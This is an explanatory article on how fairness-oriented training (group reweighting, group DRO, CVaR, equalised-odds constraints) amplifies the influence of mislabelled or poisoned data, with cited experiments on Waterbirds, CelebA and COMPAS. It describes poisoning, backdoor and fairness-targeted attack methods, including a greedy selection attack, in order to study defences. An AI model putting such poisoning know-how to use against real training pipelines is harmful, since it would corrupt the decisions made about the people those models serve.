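# The tension between fairness and robustness in machine learning

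## What fairness and robustness mean

Fairness and robustness are two properties people want in a machine-learning model besides accuracy. A fair model, in the statistical sense most of this research uses, makes favourable decisions, or mistakes, at similar rates for different groups of people. A robust model keeps working when data is damaged, whether by an attacker or by accident. The two aims can conflict. Training for fairness often gives a small group's examples more influence over the model than their number alone would, so anyone who corrupts a few of those examples gains that extra influence too.

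One example is Waterbirds, a standard image benchmark. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. The model has to tell waterbirds from land birds whatever the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. *MaskTune* (Asgari, Khani and colleagues, 2022) found that some land birds are mislabeled as waterbirds because the species have similar names. If such a bird is pasted onto a forest, it counts as one of the 56. A training rule that requires the model to do as well on this group as on the others will then push it to call a land bird on land a waterbird, which is the wrong answer for the largest group in the data.

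Even a low rate of errors of this kind can outnumber the group's correctly labeled images. About 95% of each kind of bird sits on its usual background, according to *Just Train Twice* (Liu et al., 2021), so the training set holds roughly 3,500 land birds on land. If 2% of their labels are flipped, 70 land birds are mislabeled as waterbirds on land, more than the 56 images that belong in that group. In ordinary training, those 70 images carry about 1.5% of the weight.

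*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports how much more label noise affects group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. When 30% of the Waterbirds labels were flipped at random, group DRO's accuracy on the worst group fell from 90.6% to 52.2%. The original benchmark has fewer label errors. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species are mislabelled, and that group DRO scores 90.6% on the original labels and 94.1% on corrected ones. Part of that gain may come from more accurate test labels rather than better training.

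### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It picks the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model predicts the label $y_i$ from the input $x_i$. Every example has the same weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land together account for 1.2% of the total weight.

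Work on social fairness usually defines groups by a protected attribute such as sex or race. Sagawa and colleagues instead define a group for each combination of label and attribute, which gives four groups in Waterbirds. In CelebA, a set of 162,770 celebrity photographs on which the model predicts hair colour, the smallest group has 1,387 photographs, all of blond men.

In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) found no formal definition of a minority group in earlier work, so they proposed defining it as a group with far fewer training examples than the average across all groups. The average in Waterbirds is about 1,200, so waterbirds on land and land birds on water (about 180 examples) both qualify easily. How far below the average a group must be is a matter of judgement. The definition is based on group sizes in the dataset rather than in society, which is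 why blond men can count as a minority.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. It can be much lower than the average. Sagawa and colleagues found that empirical risk minimization (ERM) reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. Such gaps are possible because a small group has little effect on the average. If a group is 1.2% of the data, getting 40% of it wrong lowers average accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

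### Three fairness notions and one table

Write $Y$ for the true outcome, $\hat Y$ for the model's prediction and $A$ for the protected attribute, each either 0 or 1. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, set out the three notions that recur in this research. **Demographic parity** asks for equal rates of positive predictions:

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1)$$

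**Equal opportunity** asks for this only among people whose true outcome is positive, so it equalises true-positive rates:

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = 1) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = 1)$$

**Equalised odds** adds the same demand for people whose true outcome is negative, and so equalises false-positive rates as well:

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y), \quad y \in \{0, 1\}$$

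Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans, and later learns who would have repaid. The numbers are invented.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 20 |
| Would repay | 60 | 10 |
| Would repay, and approved | 48 | 7 |
| Would default | 40 | 10 |
| Would default, but approved | 8 | 4 |
| Approval rate | 56% | 55% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 40% |
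| Accuracy | 80% | 65% |

The demographic-parity gap is 1 percentage point and the equal-opportunity gap is 10. The equalised-odds gap, which is the larger of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates, is 20. A regulator who looked only at approval rates would pass this model, even though it refuses good borrowers more often in group 1 than in the other group and approves bad borrowers there twice as often.

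The approval rates agree because the errors offset each other. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, use an identity that makes this visible. If $\pi$ is the share of a group whose true outcome is positive, then

$$\text{positive rate} = \pi \cdot \text{true-positive rate} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{false-positive rate}$$

For group 0 that is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and for group 1 it is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. Rivas and Frank also prove that a demographic-parity gap of zero does not limit the equal-opportunity gap. If half of each group is creditworthy, and the bank approves exactly the creditworthy half of one group and exactly the uncreditworthy half of the other, the approval rates are identical but the equal-opportunity gap is 100 percentage points.

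Hardt and colleagues had made much the same complaint about demographic parity, and added that it can rule out a perfect model. A bank that foresaw every default would approve 60% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, and that 10-point gap violates demographic parity. Equalised odds always permits a perfect model, but also a useless one that approves everybody, so meeting it shows little unless the model's accuracy is also reported.

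Papers measure even the same notion of fairness in different ways, which alone makes it risky to compare gaps between them. Here, Group 1's false positive rate is 20 points higher and its true positive rate is 10 points lower. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses the larger of the two differences, which is 20 points. *FairBalance* (2021) uses their signed average, which is 5 points.

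Another fairness notion is equality of accuracy, which *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) lists alongside statistical parity (another name for demographic parity) and equalised odds. The bank's model violates it, with a 15-point accuracy gap between groups. This notion is the closest to worst-group accuracy, but a model can have high worst-group accuracy despite a gap, because that measure depends only on the lowest group's accuracy, 65% here.

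Small groups may matter so much to an attacker because each decision has a larger effect on their rates. In the table, approving one more good borrower in group 1 raises the true-positive rate there from 70% to 80%, which closes the equal-opportunity gap. Approving one more in group 0 raises that group's rate by only 1.7 points.

### Poisoned data, altered inputs and shifted groups

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies these attacks largely by the attacker's goal. An indiscriminate attack (NIST's term is "availability poisoning") lowers the model's performance on everything. The crudest method is to flip labels, which may require altering a large share of the training data. A targeted attack aims to cause wrong answers on a few chosen inputs, such as one person's loan application. A subpopulation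 attack extends this to everyone who shares certain features, which makes it close to an attack on a group.

A backdoor attack starts with putting a trigger, say a small coloured patch, on some training images and giving them a label the attacker chooses. The model learns to associate the patch with the label. It then behaves normally until someone shows it an image with the patch. The attacker therefore needs access to both the training data and the inputs of the finished model.

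Some attackers can choose the labels of their poisoned examples (dirty-label poisoning), while others can only make small changes to examples that keep their correct label (clean-label poisoning). Clean-label backdoors usually need more poisoned examples, though NIST considers the clean-label assumption more realistic. Success rates for backdoors and subpopulation attacks are not comparable because they measure different things. For backdoors, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues count the test images that the model gets right without the trigger and wrong with it. For subpopulation attacks, they use the relative drop in accuracy on the victim group.

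An attacker can also target fairness directly. NIST notes that indiscriminate attacks usually show up in ordinary performance figures because accuracy falls. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes poisoning that widens the disparity between groups without lowering overall performance, so monitoring those figures would miss it. *Fairis* (2026) points out that when several parties train one model together, a dishonest participant can exploit a fairness-aware rule for combining their contributions.

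Theorists often prefer a model of corruption that does not depend on any particular attack. Under malicious noise, an adversary controls each training example with probability α and may replace it with anything. The adversary knows the data distribution and the learning algorithm. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) uses this model for both real attackers and unknown faults in the data. Because the model is pessimistic, guarantees under it are valuable and impossibility results are less alarming than they sound.

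Adversarial examples belong to a later stage. The training data may be clean, but someone changes an input slightly at test time so that the model misclassifies it. For a classifier $f$ and a largest permitted change $\epsilon$, the robust error is

$$\Pr\big(\exists\, \delta,\ \|\delta\| \le \epsilon : f(x+\delta) \ne y\big)$$

that is, the probability that some permitted change $\delta$ leads to a wrong answer. Robust accuracy is one minus this. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, measured it for an ordinary model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The model's error on clean images was around 7% per class. When the attack could move each pixel value by 8 steps out of 255, the error was 100%. Adversarial training, which trains on such altered images, brings that figure down. Measured robust accuracy is always relative to the attack that somebody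 ran, and a stronger attack may lower it.

The last kind of robustness is to changes in the mix of groups, with no attacker involved. Suppose the groups stay the same but their proportions change between training and use. Accuracy on the new data is then the average of the group accuracies, weighted by the new proportions, and it is lowest when every example comes from the worst group. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the accuracy under the least favourable mix. Sagawa and colleagues use the same argument for losses, which is why they speak of models "robust to group shifts".

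Group DRO's guarantee applies to changes in the proportions of the groups, not to changes within them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports results on a split of CelebA in which none of the blond men wore glasses in training and all of them did in the test. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8% on this split, compared with 89.3% on the usual one.

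### Group robustness is closer to fairness

The term "group robustness" comes from this and means high worst-group accuracy. The name is unfortunate because the goal is to perform well on the group that ordinary training neglects, which most people would call fairness. Blum and colleagues count minimax error, a closely related criterion, among their fairness constraints.

The name matters because two papers on "robustness" may recommend opposite treatments of the same image. For example, the 56 images of waterbirds on land are hard to learn and look unlike most images with their label. A researcher in group robustness wants training to put more emphasis on them. A researcher in poisoning defence, who expects poisoned examples to look different from ordinary ones, may want to remove them. *Like Oil and Water* takes its title from this conflict.

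### Protected groups are not output classes

"Fairness" also has two meanings. In papers on adversarial training, it usually refers to equal treatment of output classes, the labels the model chooses between, rather than of protected groups. Xu and colleagues define "robust fairness" as equal accuracy and equal robustness for every class, so a model is unfair if it recognises cars better than cats. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz and colleagues, 2020) uses the more careful term "inter-class fairness". *GF-Score* (2026) still measures fairness between classes, and Rivas and Frank, who do study protected groups, warn that image papers generally use "fairness" to refer to labels.

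The bank's model is nearly fair between its output classes, "will repay" and "will default", but much less fair between the protected groups. It is right about 55 of the 70 people who would repay (79%) and 38 of the 50 who would default (76%), while its accuracy differs by 15 points between the protected groups.

The causes can differ as well. Xu and colleagues found their class gaps on balanced data, where every class has the same number of images, so rarity cannot explain them. They worry that a face-identification system might protect ethnic communities unequally. In such a system, a gap between classes could become a gap between protected groups, but this is a conjecture because their experiment used images of subjects such as cats and cars, not people.

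The table pairs the fairness notions with the kinds of corruption that researchers have set against them.

| Fairness notion | Corruption | Studied by |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | Wrong training labels | *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* |
| Worst-group accuracy, with the groups guessed | Targeted, subpopulation and backdoor poisoning | Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues |
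| Equalised odds | Indiscriminate poisoning | Chang and colleagues |
| Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds | Malicious noise | Blum and colleagues |
| Demographic parity | Adversarial examples | Rivas and Frank |
| Equal accuracy and robustness across output classes | Adversarial examples | Xu and colleagues |

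## How weighting rare groups gives corrupted examples more influence

The simplest way to make a model do better on a small group is to count that group's examples more heavily. Instead of weighting all $N$ examples equally, a common method gives each of $G$ groups the same total weight and splits it evenly among the group's examples:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

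where $n_g$ is the size of group $g$. Now suppose a group has $n$ clean examples and an attacker adds $k$ poisoned ones to it. They make up $k/(n+k)$ of the group, and the group makes up $1/G$ of the objective, so their share of the total weight is

$$\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{k}{n+k}\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\frac{k}{N}$$

Suppose a training set has 9,800 majority examples, 100 clean minority examples and 100 poisoned examples labelled as minority. In ordinary training, the poisoned examples get 1% of the total weight. Weighting the two groups equally raises the poisoned share to 25%, because half of the minority group is poisoned. An attacker would need about 3,300 poisoned examples to get that much weight in ordinary training.

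The multiplier is the average group size divided by the size of the group containing the poison, here 5,000/200 = 25. Poison therefore gains most in minority groups, which are by definition far smaller than average. The first few poisoned examples gain more than later ones. A single one would get almost 50 times its ordinary weight, but no number of them in one group can take more than $1/G$ of the total. In a large group the effect reverses, and the same 100 examples placed in the majority would have 0.5% of the weight, half their ordinary share. An attacker therefore benefits only by controlling which group the examples end up in.

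Weighting rare groups also gives accidental errors more influence. If 2% of the land birds on land in Waterbirds are mislabelled as waterbirds, weighting the four groups equally raises these 70 images' share of the total training weight from 1.5% to 14%. Their effect on the model may be even larger, because examples that contradict the clean data are hard to fit and keep producing large gradients.

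People accept this risk because the weighting can improve accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues implemented the weighting by sampling each group with equal probability, which in the example above would put about 25 poisoned examples in every batch of 100. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. It fell slightly, from 66.4% to 64.8%, on MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other.

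### Weights that follow the loss

Equal weighting looks only at group sizes. Methods based on distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) also look at the loss, and this can push the share of the poison higher. For group DRO, the objective is:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta),\qquad L_g(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, equal at the start. At each step it multiplies every weight by an exponential of the group's current loss, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and updates the model using the new weights:

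$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

Suppose the losses in the earlier example are 0.1 on the majority, 0.3 on the clean minority and 2.5 on the poison (these numbers are invented). The contaminated minority group then has an average loss of 1.4. If $\eta=1$ and the losses don't change, the group's weight rises from 50% to 79%, 93% and then 98% over three steps. The poison gets half of that weight, so its share of the total rises from 25% to 49%.

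In real training, the group's loss falls as its weight grows, and the weight stops growing once the loss reaches the level of the other groups. Poisoned examples can keep the loss from falling. If the 100 poisoned examples are majority examples with the wrong label, the model cannot fit them without either memorising them or doing badly on the majority, and the group's loss and weight stay high.

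Sagawa and colleagues also tested a version that adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, because models overfit small groups more. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. The best setting, $C=2$, adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for land birds on land. Because the added term depends on group size, a small group gets extra priority regardless of how many of its examples are corrupted.

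Group DRO needs to know which group each example belongs to. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance, does not. It is the average loss over the worst fraction $\tau$ of the data:

$$\text{CVaR}_\tau(\theta)=\min_{t}\Big\{\,t+\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-t,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

The best threshold $t$ is the loss that separates the worst fraction $\tau$ from the rest. In practice, each training step computes the losses, sorts them and averages the highest. Examples above the threshold get $1/\tau$ times their ordinary weight, and all others get none. *Just Train Twice* similarly gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong.

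If every group makes up at least a fraction $\tau$ of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the CVaR, so minimising the CVaR protects even groups that nobody has identified. But to cover the 100 clean minority examples among 10,000, $\tau$ has to be 1%. If the 100 poisoned examples have the highest losses, the objective is then the average loss on those examples alone.

### Experiments with outliers

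In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters on real data. They used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. It has 5,049 training examples and four overlapping groups (white, other races, male, female). They trained a small neural network three ways, using ordinary ERM, CVaR and χ²-DRO, a relative of CVaR that weights each example in proportion to how far its loss exceeds the threshold.

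On the original data, both DRO methods did worse than ERM, and their test accuracy jumped up and down between epochs. Their training loss fell smoothly, so the optimiser was not the problem. Zhai and colleagues then trained an ERM model and removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, repeating this for five rounds in total. On the remaining 4,049 examples the DRO methods became stable, and *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025), a thesis that revisits the experiment, reports that they also beat ERM. The researchers then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random. This barely hurt ERM, but both DRO methods lost accuracy and became unstable again.

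The last step is the most convincing because the wrong labels were known. The removal step is harder to interpret. ERM predicts correctly for only 69% of people in COMPAS, so many of the 1,000 deleted examples were probably accurate records of people who did something unexpected. Deleting them makes the task easier for any method that concentrates on hard cases.

### Discarding the highest losses

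As a fix, Zhai and colleagues proposed distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), which ignores the examples with the highest losses and concentrates on the next highest. It assumes that a fraction $\alpha$ of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution and the rest is clean. In each batch it sorts the losses, drops the highest fraction $\alpha$, and applies CVaR or χ²-DRO to the rest. For CelebA, the best CVaR version used batches of 400 with $\alpha=0.5\%$ and $\tau=20\%$, so it dropped the two images with the highest losses from each batch and trained on about the next 80.

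The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. CivilComments is a collection of online comments that the model labels as toxic or not. The CelebA figures use 16 overlapping groups, so they are not comparable with Sagawa and colleagues' figures.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
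| χ²-DRO | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| χ²-DRO with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

DORO improved worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, though the gain for χ²-DRO on CelebA was within the margin of error. With CVaR on CelebA, it also raised average accuracy from 82.8% to 92.9%. Training became more stable, with the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across epochs falling from 21.5 to 16.8 points for CVaR, but this was still about twice the 8.6 points for ERM.

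A rule that discards the examples with the highest losses may discard the minority group, because a correctly labelled photograph of a blond man can have the same loss as a mislabelled photograph. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA, and these experiments discarded 0.5% or 1% of the data. The 1% rate removes 1,628 images, which is more than the total number of images of blond men.

Zhai and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose as they discarded up to 0.5% of the training data, then fell as they discarded more. They conjecture that about 0.5% of the data is noise. Accuracy may also have fallen because, beyond 0.5%, they were discarding more useful images of rare groups than errors. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

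The problem is hard to avoid because genuine rare examples and corrupted ones can look the same in the training data. Suppose model A has a loss of 0 on 99% of the data and 10 on the remaining 1%, while model B has a loss of 0.5 on everything. With $\tau=10\%$, the CVaR of A is 1 if the unusual 1% is genuine and 0 if it is junk, while the CVaR of B is 0.5 either way. B is therefore the better choice if the 1% is genuine, and A is better if it is junk, but the training data looks identical in both cases. Zhai and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove a minimum error for every learner that sees only the contaminated data. Avoiding that error requires some outside information about which rare examples are real.

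DORO needs no group labels for training, but Zhai and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose the final models and settings. When they instead picked the CelebA model with the highest average validation accuracy, DORO lost its advantage over ERM. Worst-group accuracy was 45.8% for ERM, 45.4% for CVaR with DORO and 22.1% for χ²-DRO with DORO.

### What the guarantees cover

Zhai and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee for the model that exactly minimises the DORO objective. The first says that its CVaR on clean data is close to the best achievable. If the average squared loss is bounded, the excess is at most of order $\sqrt{\alpha}$, and it shrinks faster with $\alpha$ if higher powers of the loss are bounded too. The second concerns the worst group directly. If $\tau$ is the share of the smallest group and the root-mean-square loss never exceeds $\sigma$, whatever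 the model parameters, then

$$\text{worst-group loss}\ \le\ \max\Big\{3\cdot\text{DORO objective},\ \ \frac{3\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}\Big\}$$

For CelebA, with $\tau=0.85\%$ and $\alpha=0.5\%$, the second term is about $25\sigma$. This is too large to be useful, because the assumption about $\sigma$ already limits the average loss of a group that size to $\sigma/\sqrt{\tau}$, or about $11\sigma$. The second term drops below this limit only when the corrupted fraction is less than about a ninth of the smallest group's share. The ratio of corruption to group size also matters in the theory of fair learning under malicious noise.

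There is also a gap between these theorems and the algorithm. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that there is no proof that the batch-by-batch procedure finds the minimiser or even comes close to it.

Another line of work changes the set of distributions that training guards against. Wasserstein DRO considers every distribution that one could reach by moving the data points an average distance of at most $\rho$. A few distant outliers can distort this distance badly. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, replace it with a distance that ignores the fraction $\alpha$ of the data that is most expensive to move, and they consider only distributions that satisfy an assumption about the spread of clean data. If the variance in every direction is at most 1 and the loss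 of the best model changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the excess loss on clean data is at most of order

$$L\,\big(\rho+\sqrt{d\,\alpha}\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions and 1% corruption the square root is already 1, as large as the allowed spread in any one direction. The bound improves when the loss depends on only a few combinations of the features, or when extreme values are very rare in the clean data.

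Li and colleagues object to the dependence on dimension and show that as $\rho$ shrinks to zero, the method of Nietert and colleagues becomes a variant of CVaR, which puts its weight on the examples with the largest losses. Their own method handles an adversary who can inspect the clean sample and replace any fraction $\alpha$ of it. It covers models that predict from a weighted sum of the features, such as logistic regression, with a convex loss of bounded slope. For these models, Wasserstein DRO is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on large parameters. Training then needs only averages over the data, which the algorithm replaces with estimates that outliers cannot move far. The algorithm is efficient, and its error is of order $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and does not grow with dimension. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

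Both Wasserstein guarantees concern data points that move a limited distance, not minority groups. Covering a shift from the overall population to a distinctive 1% of it would usually require a very large $\rho$. These methods partly avoid the conflict because they do not try to give rare groups more weight.

In *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023) use a milder repair. They give harder examples larger weights, up to a cap. They think DORO assumes too strong an adversary and wastes data by discarding examples, and they are mainly concerned with noise that nobody added on purpose. The cap limits the influence of any one outlier, but an attacker can still add a hundred examples that each reach it.

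### Large networks can cancel the weights

All of this assumes that the weights affect the trained model, and in large networks they may not. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton studied importance weighting, which gives training examples unequal weights to represent a different mix of data. They weighted two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a significant effect early in training, but it faded, and for most ratios the result was eventually indistinguishable from unweighted training. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, also restored some of it, according to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024).

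Later work explains why. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, every gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. The weights change the combination at each step, but from a given starting point only one total combination fits every training label exactly (provided the inputs are linearly independent), so training ends there whatever the weights. For classifiers, training ends at the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained how gradient descent reaches the same solution under different weights.

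Zhai extends the result to group DRO and to very wide neural networks, provided each example's weight settles at a positive value. In a small demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, ordinary training, importance weighting and group DRO all led a linear model to the same parameters. An L2 penalty changed this only when it was strong enough to keep the training loss above zero. The theorem does not cover CVaR and DORO because they give many examples a weight of zero.

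Sagawa and colleagues saw a similar result in practice. When they trained networks until they fitted all the CelebA training data, group DRO and ERM had the same worst-group accuracy, 41.1%. With a strong L2 penalty, group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%. The cancellation is not complete in real networks, though. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 76.9% and ERM 60.0%, even though both fitted the training data perfectly.

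The influence formula is limited when a network fits all its training data, because extra weight then no longer helps the minority or the attacker. This offers little protection, since the network also fits the poisoned examples, which keep their ordinary effect. Strong regularization and early stopping restore the benefit of group weighting by keeping the model from fitting everything, but they also make the weight on poisoned examples matter again.

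## Poisoning models trained for equalised odds

Training for equalised odds can give a small group's records extra influence even without explicit weights on examples, because the constraint compares error rates and one added record changes a small group's rates more than a large group's. Chang and colleagues (2020) tested how an attacker can exploit this. They compared models trained on the same poisoned data with and without the constraint, which few later papers have done.

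### What the attacker controls

The attacker adds records to a clean training set and cannot change or delete the ones already there. In the weaker version of the attack, adversarial sampling, the attacker picks real records from a pool and leaves their features and labels unchanged. In adversarial labelling, the attacker may also flip the labels. Chang and colleagues measure contamination as the number of added records divided by the number of clean ones, so at 10% contamination one training record in eleven comes from the attacker.

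The aim is to lower accuracy on the whole test set. To choose the best poison, the attacker would have to work out which fair model the learner would fit to every possible selection, which is far too expensive. Chang and colleagues use a greedy approximation. Their algorithm keeps a working model $\theta$, scores every record in the pool, adds the one with the highest score, takes a small training step and repeats. The score is

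$$\epsilon\cdot\ell(\theta;x,y)+\lambda\cdot\Delta\big(\theta,\;D_c\cup\{(x,y)\}^{\epsilon n}\big)$$

where $D_c$ is the clean training set, $n$ its size and $\epsilon$ the contamination. The first term is high for records that the model gets wrong. The second is the fairness gap $\Delta$, and it is high for records that make the model look unfair. A single record has no fixed share in the gap, because its effect depends on what else is in its group. The algorithm therefore calculates what the gap would be if all $\epsilon n$ poisoned records were copies of this one.

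Setting $\lambda=0$ gives an existing attack on ordinary models, which uses only the loss. Chang and colleagues give the gap 100 times the weight of the loss in their main attack on fair models. Either way, the attacker needs to know the clean training data.

### Two ways to enforce equalised odds

Chang and colleagues attacked two fair learners. One is post-processing, which Hardt and colleagues proposed together with the definition of equalised odds. It randomly changes some of an ordinary trained model's predictions. The chance of a change depends only on the person's group and the original prediction, and a linear program sets these chances to lose as little accuracy as possible.

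In the invented loan example, group 0 had a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, and group 1 had 70% and 40%. The best solution keeps the decisions for group 1 and makes those for group 0 less accurate. The bank refuses a random 20% of the group 0 applicants it would have approved, and approves a random 30% of those it would have refused. Both groups then have rates of 70% and 40%, and correct decisions fall from 93 to 79 out of 120.

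If an attacker adds three records of group 1 applicants who repaid but whom the model refuses, the group's true-positive rate appears to fall from 7 in 10 to 7 in 13. Lowering group 0's rate to match would reduce accuracy so much that the linear program instead approves everybody, which also satisfies equalised odds. The bank is then right about only 70 of the original applicants. If the three records leave the underlying model unchanged, a bank that skips the fairness step is still right about 93.

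The other learner is the reductions approach, which Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018. It enforces fairness during training and tolerates a gap of up to $\delta$ on the training data. Training is a game between two players. One fits a classifier with a penalty for each mistake, and the other raises the penalties for the mistakes that cause the current fairness violation. The result is a random mixture of classifiers. The penalties act much like the group weights of the previous section, except that they depend on the error rates in the training data, which an attacker can change.

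### Results on COMPAS

The COMPAS data on reoffending covered 5,278 people from two racial groups. Chang and colleagues describe the larger group, with 3,175 people, as white, but ProPublica's published data has 3,175 black defendants, so they probably swapped the names. A logistic regression model classifies only 66.6% of the people correctly, against 53% for always guessing the more common label. Chang and colleagues thought this low accuracy would hide the effect of an attack, so they trained a preliminary model on all the data and kept the 60% of records with the lowest loss. They split these into 2,111 for training, 528 for testing and about 528 for the attacker's pool. The other 40%, the "hard examples", also went into the pool. On the cleaned data, logistic regression reached about 94% accuracy.

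The table shows averages over 100 runs at 10% contamination. Each cell gives test accuracy in per cent, then the fairness gap on test data.

| Records added | Unconstrained | Reductions, δ = 0.1 | Reductions, δ = 0.01 | Post-processing, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 / 0.21 | 94.0 / 0.11 | 93.5 / 0.06 | 87.4 / 0.07 |
| Random | 94.3 / 0.19 | 92.1 / 0.08 | 89.2 / 0.11 | 84.3 / 0.13 |
| Selected for loss | 87.6 / 0.26 | 81.5 / 0.19 | 78.0 / 0.30 | 70.8 / 0.27 |
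| Selected for loss and gap | not reported | 80.6 / 0.29 | 73.1 / 0.37 | 71.6 / 0.53 |
| Selected for loss, labels may be flipped | 84.8 / 0.28 | 76.3 / 0.13 | 73.3 / 0.19 | 68.3 / 0.25 |
| Selected for loss and gap, labels may be flipped | not reported | 77.6 / 0.28 | 71.0 / 0.39 | 70.1 / 0.55 |

The attack that selects for loss alone gives the cleanest comparison, because all four models face the same method and it was designed for unconstrained ones. It lowers the unconstrained model's accuracy by 6.1 points and the fair models' by 12.5, 15.5 and 16.6 points, with larger drops under tighter constraints. These differences are large next to the standard deviations under attack, around 2 points. At 20% contamination, the fair models' accuracy comes close to that of a constant classifier, about 61% on the cleaned data, while the unconstrained model loses only about 10 points.

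There is weaker evidence that poisoning makes the models trained to be fair treat the groups less equally than the unconstrained model. Chang and colleagues stress that under selection alone the gap reaches 0.37 for δ = 0.01 and 0.53 for exact equalised odds, against 0.26 for the unconstrained model, but the first two figures come from an attack that targets the gap and the third from an attack on loss alone. When the attack on loss is used against all the models, the two strict ones have gaps of 0.30 and 0.27, close to the unconstrained model's 0.26, and the one with δ = 0.1 has a smaller gap of 0.19. The attack still cancels the benefit of the strict constraints, since those models had gaps of 0.06 and 0.07 on clean data.

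### Why the fair model fits the poison

The strongest attack places most of its poisoned records among people in the smaller racial group who reoffended. This subgroup makes up 7.2% of the clean training set, or about 152 people, while each of the other three combinations of race and outcome has at least 600. At 10% contamination the attacker adds 211 records in total, more than the subgroup originally contained.

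If all 211 added records are positive examples from the smaller racial group and a model misclassifies every one, its true-positive rate for that group on the poisoned data is at most 152 out of 363, or 42%, however well it performs on real data. Chang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.54 when they trained and tested an unconstrained model on the poisoned data, compared with 0.30 when the added records were random.

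An unconstrained model misclassifies nearly all of the 211 poisoned records, because they make up 9% of the training data and contradict much of the rest. A model under an equalised-odds constraint has to close the apparent gap between the groups, either by fitting the poisoned records or by making more mistakes on people in the larger group who reoffended. With δ = 0.01, the reductions model fitted about 20% of the poisoned records at 10% contamination and almost 40% at 20% contamination, while its accuracy on the clean training data fell.

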